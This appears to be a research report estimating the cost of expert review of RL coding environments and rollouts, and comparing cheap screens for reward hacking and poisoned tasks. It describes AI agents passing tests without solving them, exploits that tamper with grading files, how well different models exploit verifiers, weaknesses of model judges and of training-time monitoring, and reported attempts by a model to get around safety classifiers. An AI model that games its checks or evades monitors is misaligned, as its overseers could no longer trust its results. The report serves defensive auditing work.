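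Huang and colleagues did not measure how much time this saves a human reader. The model takes three to five seconds to label a run, and the paper's figure of under two minutes is for a visitor trying a demonstration. Two models gave the same label in 91% of 22 cases, but this is weak evidence that the labels are correct, since both models could make the same mistake. A reader who sees a suggested label first may also accept it too readily.

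A third aid is to read backwards. In *CodeTracer*, the annotators started from the failing test, looked for the step that had produced the error, and traced back through the decisions that led to it until they reached the first mistake. The person still has to judge every link, and these annotators had the reference solution and could run the environment to settle unclear cases. When two people independently labelled a random 15% of the runs, Cohen's kappa was 0.73, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa measures consistency, not speed, so the estimates below assume that this method saves no time.

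Reading backwards from a failing test works only if the rollout failed. An audit for reward hacking or poison has to include successful rollouts, because training reinforces them. Huang and colleagues describe a run in which the agents' correct answer hid eight wasted search cycles and a check whose conclusion contradicted its reasoning. For a successful coding rollout, an expert could start from the final patch and trace how the agent arrived at each change. That would probably reveal a hard-coded answer, but it would miss actions that don't show in the patch.

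Giving one reader several rollouts of the same task may also help. Li and colleagues assigned each annotator all the runs of a task, which let the annotator learn the task once and recognise repeated failures. Training already produces such groups. Xiaomi, for example, reports 16 rollouts per prompt. If the fixed 8.6 minutes in the first extrapolation is the time it takes to understand the task, reading all 16 together would save about 8 minutes per rollout, which is a quarter of the time for a 33-step run and 4% for a 300-step one. Recognising repeated behaviour could save more, though it might also lead a reader to skim the one rollout that differs.

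### Agreement, and the cost of a second reader

Despite this effort, readers often disagree. Zhang and colleagues collected more than one reading for 294 of their runs. Across 310 pairs of readings, the two students named the same responsible role in 66.1% of cases and exactly the same step in 40.3%. When they chose different steps, the steps were rarely close together, and in 38.1% of all pairs they were more than 20 apart. Agreement was lower in an earlier practice round on 100 runs, at 53.7% for the role and 24.7% for the step. Two experts later settled the disagreements.

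These percentages put a rough ceiling on how often a single reader is right. If each run has one correct answer, two readers who are both right must agree, so both find the correct step in at most 40.3% of cases. If all readers are also equally accurate and their errors are independent, a single reader finds the correct step at most √0.403, or about 63%, of the time. For the responsible role, the ceiling is about 81%.

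Noticing that something is wrong is easier than finding the exact step where it started, so these ceilings do not estimate reviewer sensitivity. They are still a reason for caution about the 0.8 used in the earlier examples, especially if readers spend only half an hour on a long rollout.

Agreement also appears to fall as runs get longer. Three people annotated each run in Qi and colleagues' benchmark. Fleiss' kappa, a version of the same measure for more than two people, was 0.91 on customer-service and other tool-use tasks averaging 29 steps, and 0.67 on coding runs averaging 120 steps. Coding may be harder to judge, so the difference isn't necessarily due to length.

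A second reader also marks steps that the first did not. In and colleagues had three experts mark faulty steps. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8% and only one marked 56.1%. These shares imply that one expert marks 53% of those steps on average, and two experts together mark 81%. Not every extra mark is a real error, because experts can disagree about how to approach a task. For example, one may expect the agent to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code.

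A second independent reading doubles the time for a 300-step rollout, from 3.5 to 7 hours. If a third person reads the whole rollout whenever the first two disagree about the responsible role, and they disagree as often as the students did, the average rises to about 8.2 hours. Having three people read every rollout would take 10.5 hours per rollout.

Having the second person check the first person's labels takes less time than a second independent reading. In *TRAIL*, each verification round took 20 minutes, half as long as the first pass on a SWE-bench run. At that ratio, checking a 3.5-hour reading would add about 1.75 hours. In the sets used to measure agreement, reviewers changed the labels on 5% to 6% of the logged calls. But 29% of calls in the full benchmark contained an error, so the changes could affect nearly a fifth of the calls with errors. Someone who starts from existing labels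 may also be less likely to notice errors the first reader missed.

### Estimates per rollout

The estimates below cover reading alone and leave out any time spent running code.

| Estimate | What the reader does | Basis | Hours, one reader | Hours, two readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Finds one error in a failed run of about 150 steps, with summaries | Measured by Zhang and colleagues | 0.6 | 1.2 |
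| Middle | Judges every step of a 300-step rollout | Extrapolated from In and colleagues | 3.5 | 7 |
| High | Reads every word of 500,000 tokens | Calculated at 250 words a minute | 25 | 50 |

At the middle estimates, an expert needs 3.5 hours to read one long rollout and two hours to vet a coding environment for defects. The 1,200 expert hours that would cover 600 such environments would therefore cover about 340 rollouts, or 2,000 at the low estimate of reading time and 48 at the high one.

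The low estimate is reasonable when the reviewer knows that a run failed and wants to find out why. It is too low for a poison search, which often has no visible failure to explain. The middle estimate is a better minimum for a poison search, although it also comes from runs that failed in ordinary work.

The security ratings in *TRAIL* probably include too few examples of dangerous behaviour to show how long it takes to spot. Deshpande and colleagues compared the annotators' ratings with those of eight models of very different ability. The correlation on security was 1.00 in every case where a model could process the runs. The most likely explanation is that few runs contained unsafe behaviour, so the ratings hardly varied.

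An expert could read a rollout for 25 hours and still not recognise poison. A trigger can be an ordinary phrase, and a single rollout may contain no sign that the model behaves differently without it. In that case, reading a second rollout of the same task without the phrase could reveal more than rereading the first.

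## Review hours against the size of a training run

An expert takes about two hours to vet one coding environment and half an hour or more to read a rollout for the first time. A training run produces dozens or hundreds of rollouts from each environment, so reviewing all the environments takes far less time than reading all the rollouts. The size of the run determines how much less, and whether a developer could afford either.

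### What developers disclose

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, a developer of open-weight models, describes one of the largest disclosed training runs. Reflection gathered several million tasks, filtered them to nearly one million, and generated more than 100 million rollouts, or roughly 100 per task, in four weeks on about 10,500 GPUs. The median rollout took about 12 minutes, and about 2% took more than an hour. The tasks include mathematics and science questions, which are much quicker to check than a coding environment.

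Other developers report smaller numbers. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists 24,667 coding tasks drawn from GitHub and 1,827 general-task environments built by an automated agent. *MiMo-V2.6* shows a timeline of 30 training steps. At Xiaomi's rate of about 25,000 rollouts per step, a run of that length produces about 750,000 rollouts.

Research experiments are smaller still. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) trained on 2,200 generated environments with 16 rollouts per prompt. The trained model's episodes had a median of 31 turns but a mean of about 60, and one in twenty ran to 211 turns or more. A budget based on the median episode would therefore underestimate total reading time. In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Tencent trained on 256 repositories and generated 40,960 rollouts per run, or 160 per repository.

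OpenAI, Anthropic and Google appear not to publish comparable counts for their leading models, though a full search of their system cards might find some. Barber and Denain describe the market for environments as "largely behind closed doors". Estimates for those companies have to start from spending or from the practices of more open developers.

### The compute spent on each environment

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimate how much compute a developer spends on one task:

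500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens × 64 rollouts = $480 per training run

$480 × 5 uses = $2,400 over the task's lifetime

The $15 is the price of a million output tokens from the model Grok 4. Erdil and colleagues treat this as the opportunity cost, because a developer could have sold the same computing time. The 64 rollouts come from the training of DeepSeek-R1, an earlier reasoning model. The rollout length is a forecast based on their August 2025 estimate of around 100,000 tokens for the average rollout on a frontier task, which they assumed would grow fivefold within a year. They consider five uses per task conservative, counting research runs as well as the final one. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) also refers to reusing tasks in new training runs.

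Erdil and colleagues made the estimate for Mechanize, which sells environments. They use it to argue that laboratories should pay thousands of dollars per task, so Mechanize benefits if its customers believe the estimate.

Several of the assumptions look high. The price of a model's output includes a markup over the cost of running it, and many training tasks are short. If a long rollout costs between $0.10 and $1 and a hard task gets 100 to 1,000 rollouts over its lifetime, those rollouts cost $10 to $1,000 in total. Rollouts also didn't lengthen as forecast in Xiaomi's run. More than a year later, they still averaged no more than about 150,000 tokens, though Xiaomi penalised long solutions.

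Xiaomi's costs allow a more direct check. It spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for the larger of its two models and $0.9 million for the smaller. If each run lasted at least 30 steps, the average cost per rollout was at most about $3.45 for the larger model and $1.20 for the smaller. The Mechanize estimate was $7.50. At Xiaomi's rates, 320 rollouts (64 in each of five uses) would cost up to about $1,100 for the larger model and $380 for the smaller.

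A figure from Mercor, a supplier, supports the same conclusion. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a talk to companies that train their own models, Mercor's chief executive Brendan Foody says that one run used 1,800 tasks and about $500,000 of compute. That is roughly $280 of compute per task.

Erdil and colleagues also expect spending on tasks to rise in proportion to spending on compute, because a shortage of either wastes the other. But developers can buy more compute from an industry that already produces it at scale, while making more good environments requires recruiting, training and managing people. Spending on environments could plausibly stay closer to a tenth of spending on compute. In that case, a task that uses $2,400 of compute would have a budget of $240, and a $200 expert review would take most of it.

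### Reviewing a pool of 10,000 environments

Suppose a developer has 10,000 coding environments and uses each one in five training runs, with 64 rollouts each time, for a total of 3.2 million rollouts. Reviewing every environment once, at two hours each, takes 20,000 hours, or 10 person-years at 2,000 working hours a year. At the $100 an hour assumed earlier, the review costs $2 million. The compute costs $24 million based on the Mechanize figure, so the review adds about 8%.

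Reading every rollout once, at 30 minutes each, would take 1.6 million hours, or 800 person-years. Paying the readers would cost $160 million, nearly seven times the cost of the compute. Judging every step of a 300-step rollout takes an estimated 3.5 hours, and at that rate the total rises to 5,600 person-years and $1.12 billion.

The table applies the same two rates, 2 hours per item and 30 minutes per item, to runs of very different sizes. Both rates are too high for many items in the first and last rows, because Tencent trained a small model and Reflection's pool includes simple questions. The gap between the two jobs is still large in every row.

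| Run or pool | Environments or tasks | Hours to vet them all | Rollouts | Hours to read them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* | 256 | 512 | 40,960 | 20,480 |
| Example pool | 10,000 | 20,000 | 3.2 million | 1.6 million |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | About 1 million | 2 million | 100 million | 50 million |

A larger training budget doesn't make reading rollouts more affordable, because each extra rollout needs a reader as well as compute. Using the Mechanize figure, a rollout costs $7.50 to generate and $50 to read. An expert would have to read it in four and a half minutes for the two costs to be equal, but could spend 24 hours reviewing a whole environment before the review cost as much as the compute. Using the upper limit from Xiaomi's larger model, the break-even points are about two minutes per rollout and 11 hours per environment.

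A well-funded developer could therefore have each of these 10,000 environments reviewed once, but could not realistically have every rollout read. At 30 minutes per rollout, one person would need more than six years to read those from a single Xiaomi training step.

Reading a sample is much more manageable, since one rollout from each of the 10,000 environments takes 5,000 hours. Foody says that Mercor generates ten rollouts per task and uses a mixture of automated systems and human review to check whether the scores are right. Having people read all ten would take 50,000 hours and cost $5 million, and would cover about 3% of the 3.2 million rollouts.

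Even a complete review goes out of date when the environments change. In DeepSeek's coding pipeline, a repair agent fixes tasks that fail inspection and adjusts checks that are too easy or too hard. Tencent's method patches environments during training. An expert's review covers only the version they saw, so a developer would have to freeze each environment or check every later change. If every environment changed before each of its four later uses, and each check took half an hour, the total review time would double to 40,000 hours.

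### When a full review becomes too expensive

The example depends on a moderate number of environments, a fairly quick review and expensive training. The next table varies the number of environments, the review hours and the reviewers' pay.

| Case | Environments | Hours each | Pay per hour | Person-years | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example pool | 10,000 | 2 | $100 | 10 | $2 million |
| Higher pay | 10,000 | 2 | $300 | 10 | $6 million |
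| Search for poison as well | 10,000 | 6 | $100 | 30 | $6 million |
| Poison search by three experts | 10,000 | 18 | $100 | 90 | $18 million |
| Research environments | 10,000 | 20 | $100 | 100 | $20 million |
| As many as DeepSeek's coding tasks | 24,667 | 2 | $100 | 25 | $4.9 million |
| As many as Reflection's tasks | 1,000,000 | 2 | $100 | 1,000 | $200 million |

Within a plausible range, experts' hourly pay affects the cost of review least. Foody mentions $150 an hour, which would raise the cost of the example from $2 million to $3 million. The number of hours matters more. A search for poison by one expert would cost $6 million, a quarter of the $24 million compute cost, and a search by three experts would cost $18 million. Reviewing research environments would cost close to the full $24 million, although their rollouts are often longer, so the compute would probably cost more too.

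The comparison also changes if compute is cheap. At $0.10 to $1 per rollout, the 3.2 million rollouts cost between $320,000 and $3.2 million. The basic $2 million review would then cost about 0.6 to 6 times as much as the compute. The developer might still be able to afford the review, but it would no longer be a small addition to the compute bill.

Full review of a large pool of inexpensive tasks can cost far more than training on them, as Reflection's run shows. Four weeks on 10,500 GPUs is about 7 million GPU-hours. At an assumed $4 per GPU-hour, the run cost about $28 million, or $28 per task. A two-hour review of every task would cost $200 million, about seven times the cost of the run. Even at ten minutes per task, review would cost about $17 million.

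Xiaomi's run may be similar. At 1,568 prompts per step, thirty steps use about 47,000 prompts. If each prompt came from a different task that needed a two-hour review, the reviews would cost $9.4 million, compared with $2.6 million to train the larger model. The actual cost is probably lower, because tasks can repeat and not every prompt needs a coding expert. Xiaomi could also spread the cost over both models and any later ones that use the same tasks.

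### Money and people

Barber and Denain cite a report by the technology news site The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the year from September 2025. They put OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute for 2026 at around $19 billion. Neither figure is a confirmed expense, but a $2 million review would be trivial compared with either.

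But a developer spending $1 billion would have far more than 10,000 environments to review. At $2,000 per task, it could buy 500,000 tasks. Reviewing each for two hours would take one million hours, or 500 people working for a year, and would cost $100 million, a tenth of the purchase price. At $200 per task, it could buy five million tasks, and reviewing them would cost another $1 billion.

The only large figure for the supply of experts comes from Mercor, a company that sells their work. Foody claims that its network supplied 2.5 million expert hours in one quarter, equivalent to about 5,000 people working full-time. He also says that some frontier laboratories "might buy" 50,000 tasks a month. Reviewing that many at two hours each would occupy 600 people full-time. Foody was speaking to potential customers at an investor's event and offered no independent evidence for either number.

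If the claim about hours is right, vetting the example pool would take less than 1% of the network's hours in a quarter. Reading every rollout for half an hour would take 1.6 million hours, which the network could supply in about two months, at a cost of $160 million. For a run like Reflection's, reading every rollout for half an hour would occupy the whole network for five years.

Many of those hours would not help with this work. Foody's examples of experts include lawyers, doctors and bankers as well as software engineers. Someone looking for poison in a coding environment has to understand its programming language, its build scripts and the packages it installs. There appears to be no public count of people who can do this well, and it is hard to say who qualifies without measuring how often reviewers catch poison.

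An audit for poison also requires reviewers who are independent of the people who built the environments, so that a contractor who altered a task on purpose can't approve it or have a close colleague do so. Using a different supplier reduces this risk but gives another company access to the training data. According to Barber and Denain, laboratories build environments in-house partly to keep their training priorities confidential. A laboratory may therefore trust far fewer experts with a full audit than it could hire.

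Barber and Denain's interviewees worried more about supervising experts than about finding them. One founder said that finding experts "isn't that hard, but managing them and doing quality control is hard." Another said the limit on the company's revenue was the difficulty of producing more tasks at the required quality. The interviews were about building tasks, but a large review project would need the same kind of supervision.

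A researcher they interviewed also asked how a laboratory can make sure that contractors aren't just using language models. If a reviewer in an audit copies a model's verdict, the laboratory pays expert rates for another model-based screen, which might miss the same poison as the earlier automated checks.

If a fifth of the 10,000 environments need a second review and there is one supervisor for every ten reviewers, the total rises from 20,000 to 26,400 hours. If poor planning caused an overrun as large as the one in *AgentHorizon*, the total would be about 62,000 hours, or $6.2 million. Even the original 20,000 hours is about 50 times what the engineers spent on the SWE-Bench Pro repair, so there is little experience of running expert reviews this large.

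A team of 40 could vet the pool in about three months, but Reflection's run lasted four weeks, and finishing in that time would take 125 people working full-time. Reflection also changed its task mixture five times during training and introduced harder software-engineering tasks when the run was 83% complete. Unless experts had vetted those tasks in advance, the developer would have to delay them or train on them unreviewed.

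A large laboratory reviewing about 10,000 valuable environments would probably run short of trusted reviewers and experienced supervisors before it ran short of money. If it had a million inexpensive tasks instead, cost alone would rule out a two-hour review of each. Reflection used automated judges to vet its tasks, and had expert annotators check how well the judges performed on command-line terminal tasks.

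## Choosing the cheap screens: what each costs and what it catches

A developer with too many environments for full expert review needs cheaper checks to decide which ones the experts see. These checks cost from under a cent to a few dollars per item, compared with about $200 for a two-hour review. Rajan measured some of these costs. The other figures below are estimates that assume $0.10 per container-hour and $3 per million input tokens, and exclude the cost of output tokens. List prices differ several-fold between models, so the estimates give only the order of magnitude.

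### Building the environment and running known solutions

The cheapest screen uses software, with no model, to build the container and run the verifier on the reference solution and an empty one. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection ran each solution five times on its command-line tasks and kept a task only if the reference always scored 1.0 and the empty solution always scored 0.0. For tasks drawn from code repositories, it repeated the test through the same submission and grading path that training uses, because a task can work in isolation but fail under the training system's resource limits.

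If each run takes five minutes, ten runs take 50 minutes of machine time and cost about 8 cents. Checking 10,000 environments this way would cost about $830.

Repeating the runs exposes verifiers that score the same work inconsistently. A verifier that wrongly fails the reference solution half the time has only a 3% chance of passing it five times in a row. If it wrongly fails the solution one time in ten, the chance is 59%. Five runs therefore catch the worst cases but miss many mildly unstable verifiers.

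The larger weakness is that these runs try only two solutions. The Django task passes the check despite its weak test. Every task in the repaired SWE-Bench Pro also passed, but Rajan still found loopholes in some of them.

Rajan also tested verifiers with wrong answers, again without a model, on 40 tasks from Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark in which the output is scientific data. A script spoiled the reference solution's output in known ways, such as scaling the numbers, shuffling the rows or cutting the file short, and ran all 780 spoiled outputs through the real verifiers. The verifiers for five tasks accepted an output they should have rejected. One checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full reward when the locations of the minima were missing. Models that attacked the benchmark directly had not exploited any of these five tasks. The method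 suits tasks that produce tables or numbers. With a code patch, it is harder to know in advance that a change makes the result wrong.

### A model that compares the instruction, tests and reference

A language model can do a rough version of the review that takes an expert about half an hour. Reflection first gave models each full coding task, including the reference solution, and had them look for tests that required more than the instruction did, reference solutions with hard-coded answers, and verifier commands that hid failures. It then ran a stricter review without the reference solution, so that a model could not treat a requirement as obvious just because the solution met it. This second review should expose flaws like the one in the SWE-Bench Pro task whose reference solution silently removes `.app` from a name.

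The stricter review checked whether the instruction and the visible code determined every tested requirement, whether the tests enforced the requested behaviour, and whether a trivial or incomplete solution could pass. The model was given each question three times, and a single valid negative answer rejected the task. If each call reads 30,000 tokens, the nine calls cost about 80 cents per task, or $8,100 for 10,000 tasks.

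Rejecting a task if any call rejects it catches more flaws but also rejects more sound tasks. Suppose each call detects a given flaw 60% of the time and calls make mistakes independently. At least one of three calls will detect the flaw 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, of the time. If each call also has a 5% chance of rejecting a sound task, nine calls will reject 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%, of sound tasks. These rates are invented, and calls to the same model probably share many mistakes, which would lower both the 94% and the 37%.

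Reflection could tolerate many false alarms because it started with several million tasks and could discard the rejected ones. In a cascade, each false alarm goes to an expert, who spends about two hours on it.

The model in this screen doesn't run code, so its judgment that a wrong patch would pass the tests is only a prediction. It also misses problems in files it isn't given, such as a malicious package inside the container image.

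### An agent that tries to pass without solving the task

An attack produces stronger evidence, because the verifier either accepts the patch or rejects it. In Rajan's experiment, the attacking model received the issue, the fail-to-pass tests and the first 30 lines of the reference solution, and proposed up to three patches per task. Patches that it gave a confidence rating of at least 7 out of 10 were then run in the task's container.

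One pass with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1.43 for 50 tasks, about 3 cents each. Two passes with Claude Sonnet 5.5, one of them without the excerpt from the reference, cost $3.32, also about 3 cents per task per pass. Including repeated attacks and the comparisons described below, the checks on 49 tasks cost $14.36 in API calls, about 29 cents per task, and took a few hours of container time.

The stronger model therefore cost nearly the same per pass, and it raised the share of tasks found hackable from 22.4% to 57.8%. Each of its three runs found 28 or 29 of the 49 tasks hackable, and together they found 35, or 71%. Without the excerpt from the reference solution, the average share per run fell to 32.0%. This is closer to what a model could discover during training, when it doesn't see the reference.

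The gap between attackers is just as wide on command-line tasks. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), three models attacked the same 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. The table gives the share of tasks that each model exploited at least once with no help, with descriptions of publicly known exploits, and with access to the verifier's code.

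| Attacking model | No help | Known exploits described | Verifier code visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.3% | 46.1% | 95.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.6% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

An auditor who used only Gemini 3.1 Pro, without help, would have cleared 63% of these tasks, compared with 13% for Claude Opus 5. A clean result therefore depends on the screen as well as the environment, and it means little unless the auditor also reports which model attacked, how many attempts it had and what it could see. Showing the attacker the verifier's code costs little, and it more than doubled the weakest attacker's success rate.

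These 102 tasks are not a random sample, because Zeng and colleagues chose tasks that a smaller model could solve honestly. A model also decided which successful attacks counted as reward hacks. In a wider audit of 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks, three frontier models without access to the verifier's code exploited 409 tasks, or 22%.

Some loopholes are common enough to close before paying for attacks. Many exploits work because the agent shares a sandbox with the verifier and can tamper with the grading. Zeng and colleagues moved grading into a separate sandbox and copied over only the expected outputs. Claude Opus 5's success rate with known exploits fell from 100% of tasks to 27.5%. It could still exploit 99% of tasks when it could read the verifier's code, so separate sandboxes don't fix weak tests.

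An agent that works on a task over many turns costs more than a single request for patches. If it reads 500,000 tokens, it costs about $1.50 per task, or $15,000 for 10,000 tasks. Reflection gave such an agent a full list of known types of reward hack, told it to try different approaches, and discarded every command-line task it exploited.

A successful attack still needs checking, because the attacker sometimes solves the task. When Rajan withheld the reference solution from Claude Sonnet 5.5, 28 of its 91 passing patches were the real fix. The model had named one of them "minimal true fix". When a bug takes one line to repair, the shortest patch that passes the tests may well be the correct one.

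### Running suspect patches beside the reference

The execution check separates these cases. Rajan's version first compares the text of each suspect patch with the reference, ignoring spaces and comments, which identifies exact copies at no cost. For the remaining patches, a model writes a short script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and labels each input by whether the issue describes it. The script runs twice on the reference and once on each suspect patch. The check drops any input that gives different results in the two reference runs, because random or time-dependent results would otherwise look like errors.

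The check costs less than most of the screens that supply its patches. The probes for the 49 tasks cost $4.18, about 9 cents per task. Probing 876 patches from the rollouts used to train the open model SWE-agent-LM cost $45.88, about 5 cents each. A later audit of 400 rewarded rollouts from a public Nvidia dataset cost $2.51, about 0.6 cents each. The check comes late in the sequence because it needs a passing patch to examine.

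It can catch defects that comparing documents might miss. In the Nvidia data, Rajan found two tasks whose tests covered only unrelated work that the original programmers had included in the same change. A patch could earn full reward without fixing the issue.

However, a patch that behaves differently from the reference is not always wrong. Of the 169 SWE-agent-LM patches that did so on an input described in the issue, a reviewing model classed 60 as wrong, 91 as harmless and 18 as unclear. Many of the harmless differences were in ordering or formatting, and in 15 cases the patch followed the issue more closely than the reference did. Experts reviewing all 169 would spend more than half their time on harmless differences, though those 15 cases would reveal tasks whose instruction and reference disagree.

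The check can also miss real errors, because a patch may match the reference on every input the model tried and still differ on others.

### How often model verdicts survive execution

Rajan's attempt to repair the hackable tasks shows why it is important to run the code. A model wrote new tests meant to block each exploit, and a model judge then decided whether each test would work. A test blocks an exploit if the reference solution passes it and the exploit fails it, so in most cases running both against the test settles the question.

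The judge claimed 92 times that a test blocked an exploit. Running the code could settle 61 of these claims, and 30 of those were wrong. In 14 cases the reference solution itself failed the test, and in 16 the exploit passed it. When software first removed tests that the reference solution failed, the judge did somewhat better, with 16 wrong claims out of 42. In one configuration, the judge reported that seven of eight hackable tasks were fully repaired, but running the code confirmed only one.

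The experiment covered only eight hackable tasks and a single model family. Predicting what a test will do is also harder than some other checks auditors give to models, such as whether an instruction names the output file. But the result applies directly to any screen that relies on a model to judge whether a set of tests is strong enough. The models were also unreliable at writing tests. Of the new tests that gave a clear result, 62% failed on the reference solution.

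A model can propose an exploit, an extra test or an input, but wherever possible the proposal should therefore be run to determine whether it works. An error or a skipped run should count as unresolved, not as a pass. In 31 of the 92 claims, a test could not be inserted, crashed on the reference, or targeted an exploit that could not be applied. One of Rajan's own scripts had earlier applied only the parts of a patch that fitted, then run the tests without raising an error.

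Execution has limits as well:

- It cannot show whether an ambiguous instruction is fair, or whether a difference in behaviour matters to a user.
- It has nothing to compare against if a research task has no reference solution, and it gives false reassurance if the reference is wrong.
- It cannot reveal why an environment contains a flaw.

These questions need judgement from an expert or, less reliably, a model. Rajan let the reviewing model dismiss differences that execution had found but not add new ones, which limited the harm its mistakes could do. Even so, a second model confirmed only 56 of the 60 patches classed as wrong and classed 32 more as wrong. The estimated share of wrong patches is therefore 6.4% if both models must agree and 10.5% if either is enough. Patches on which the models disagree are good candidates for expert review.

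### Two pipelines that put the cheap checks first

Kim, Uhlig and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal-Bench-LILT*, describe a cascade of the kind an audit would use. Their benchmark consists of 300 command-line tasks in ten languages, each involving a problem specific to that language or region. Every task goes through four layers in order of cost:

1. Software checks the files, the container and whether the reference solution passes.
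2. A small model, Gemini 3 Flash, judges questions such as whether an agent could infer each tested behaviour from the task or from common local knowledge.
3. One person reviews the task and re-examines the automated results.
4. A more senior person independently repeats that review and checks for overlap with other tasks.

People see only the tasks that pass the first two layers. Kim and colleagues rejected about 25% of the tasks they reviewed, even though fewer than 10% of the screened applicants had qualified to write them. That percentage covers rejections at any stage, so we can't tell from it how many flaws only a person noticed. Two agents also helped the reviewers by gathering evidence and citing it in a report. The team revised the agents' instructions using the reviewers' feedback.

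This pipeline sends forward the tasks that look sound, because it is meant to build a benchmark and a person will review each of them anyway. An audit with few expert hours has to send forward the tasks that look suspicious instead, so nobody reads most of the tasks that pass the screen.

Reflection's pipeline is closer to that situation. After the build checks, an agentic judge, a model that can use tools to investigate, ran more than 15 quality checks on every command-line task. One compared the requirements in the instruction with the behaviours the verifier tested. A strong model then attempted each task, and Reflection discarded those the model could not solve within a set number of attempts. The attacking agent described above removed further tasks.

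The expert annotators who tested these checks had a narrower job than the reviewers of *Terminal-Bench-LILT*. They identified cases where a model's judgement departed from the purpose of the check, and Reflection rewrote the definitions in response. Reflection also added to the definitions when it found a new flaw across a whole batch, such as synthetic tasks in which the agent was supposed to treat a program as a black box but could take it apart. This use of expert time scales well because one correction can improve a check that runs on a million tasks. However, it depends on the annotators seeing examples of the flaw, and they may never see a rare or deliberate one.

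### A model judge that reads rollouts

Rollouts can reveal problems that no inspection anticipated, but there are far more rollouts than environments. At $3 per million tokens, a model can read a 500,000-token rollout for $1.50, with a range of 50 cents to $2.50 at prices from $1 to $5 per million. At $1.50 each, reading all 3.2 million rollouts from the example pool of 10,000 environments would cost $4.8 million, more than twice the $2 million for an expert review of every environment. Reading one rollout per environment would cost $15,000.

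A judge can often work from less text. During training, Reflection had a model examine the submitted code and the verifier whenever a submission for a coding task passed the tests. If the model found a successful hack, the submission received zero reward. Reading 20,000 tokens of code costs about 6 cents, but the judge misses anything the agent did that doesn't show in its submission. Reflection also compared rollouts of the same task, looking for nearly identical patches with different scores, which would suggest an unstable verifier.

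At this scale, even a low rate of false alarms would take up a lot of expert time. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of 3.2 million sound rollouts, experts would have 32,000 to review. At half an hour each, that would take 16,000 hours, not much less than the 20,000 hours needed to vet every environment. Counting flags by environment would help. Each environment has 320 rollouts, so a sound one would collect about three false flags on average, whereas one in which the model cheats in a tenth of its rollouts could collect up to 32 genuine flags. The method works less well if the judge repeatedly misreads an ordinary feature of one environment.

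Model judges agree with one another more often than they agree with people. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judge whether agents had taken them. The two judges agreed on 93.6% of runs. People also checked 25 deliberately difficult runs. The models agreed with each other on 23 of these, but each matched the human label on only 19. In five of the 23, the human label was different from the one both models gave. The difficult runs can't show how accurate the judges are overall, but they show that a second model doesn't always catch the first one's mistakes.

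One way to avoid a judge is to plant shortcuts that software can detect. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026), language models play games with access to a set of files, one of which may contain the hidden solution. Reading that file triggers an automatic flag. Across 12 models, an average of 17.2% of trajectories triggered some kind of flag. The method measures how readily a model cheats and detects only the cheats its designers prepared for, so it cannot replace a search for unknown flaws in an environment.

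Among laboratories, OpenAI gives the clearest account of how much it scans. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring cascade. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity on every token it generates and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the model's reasoning and actions. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

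OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Previously, monitoring didn't cover all training runs with tools. The classifiers scan every rollout covered by the policy, and the investigators read only those the classifiers send them. OpenAI estimates the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. For the example pool, with compute costs of $24 million, that would also be $4.8 million. The match with the earlier estimate is a coincidence of the assumed prices, but it suggests that the amount is realistic.

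OpenAI doesn't give the share of rollouts that people read, but it must be very small in any large run. If 100 people had read full-time for the four weeks of Reflection's run, at half an hour per rollout, they would have covered about 32,000 of its 100 million rollouts, or 0.03%.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has a section on training data review, and another Anthropic system card has one on monitoring behaviour during training. The Opus 5 card's summary mentions attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. That rate comes from internal use of the model, so it can't be used as an estimate for training rollouts.

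### Which screens could notice tampering

Developers built most of these screens to find accidental defects, and a poisoned environment can pass many of them. Roesner and Kohno's certificate tasks, for example, would pass the build and execution checks. They would also pass Reflection's solvability filter, because a strong model can solve them by switching off certificate verification.

Reflection's ambiguity judge might do better. It looks for verifiers that reject reasonable readings of the instruction and, where practical, writes and runs an alternative solution. If the instruction asks for code that fetches a page over HTTPS, a function that verifies certificates is a reasonable answer, and the tests would reject it. The judge would probably report an unfair test, not an attack, but the task would still reach an expert or be thrown out. There appears to be no published evaluation of the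 judge on this kind of task.

The execution check is more useful when an attacker weakens the tests and leaves the reference alone. One of the wrong patches that Rajan found in training data removed the HTTPS check from a login service and still passed the tests. Nothing suggests that anyone had loosened those tests on purpose, but the comparison would have worked just as well if someone had, because it depends only on how the code behaves.

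The table summarises the costs and compares the two uses. The last column is a judgement based on how each screen works, because none of these costs comes from a search for poison.

| Screen | Cost per item | Accidental defects it can find | Tampering it might reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build, reference and empty solutions | $0.08, estimated | Broken builds, unstable verifiers | Very little |
| Model compares instruction, tests and reference | $0.80 for nine calls, estimated | Unstated requirements, weak tests | Tests that demand unsafe code, if the model has instructions to look |
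| Attack with a single request | $0.03, from Rajan | Weak tests | Loopholes left on purpose |
| Attack by an agent over many turns | $1.50, estimated | Weak tests, exposed grading files | Loopholes left on purpose |
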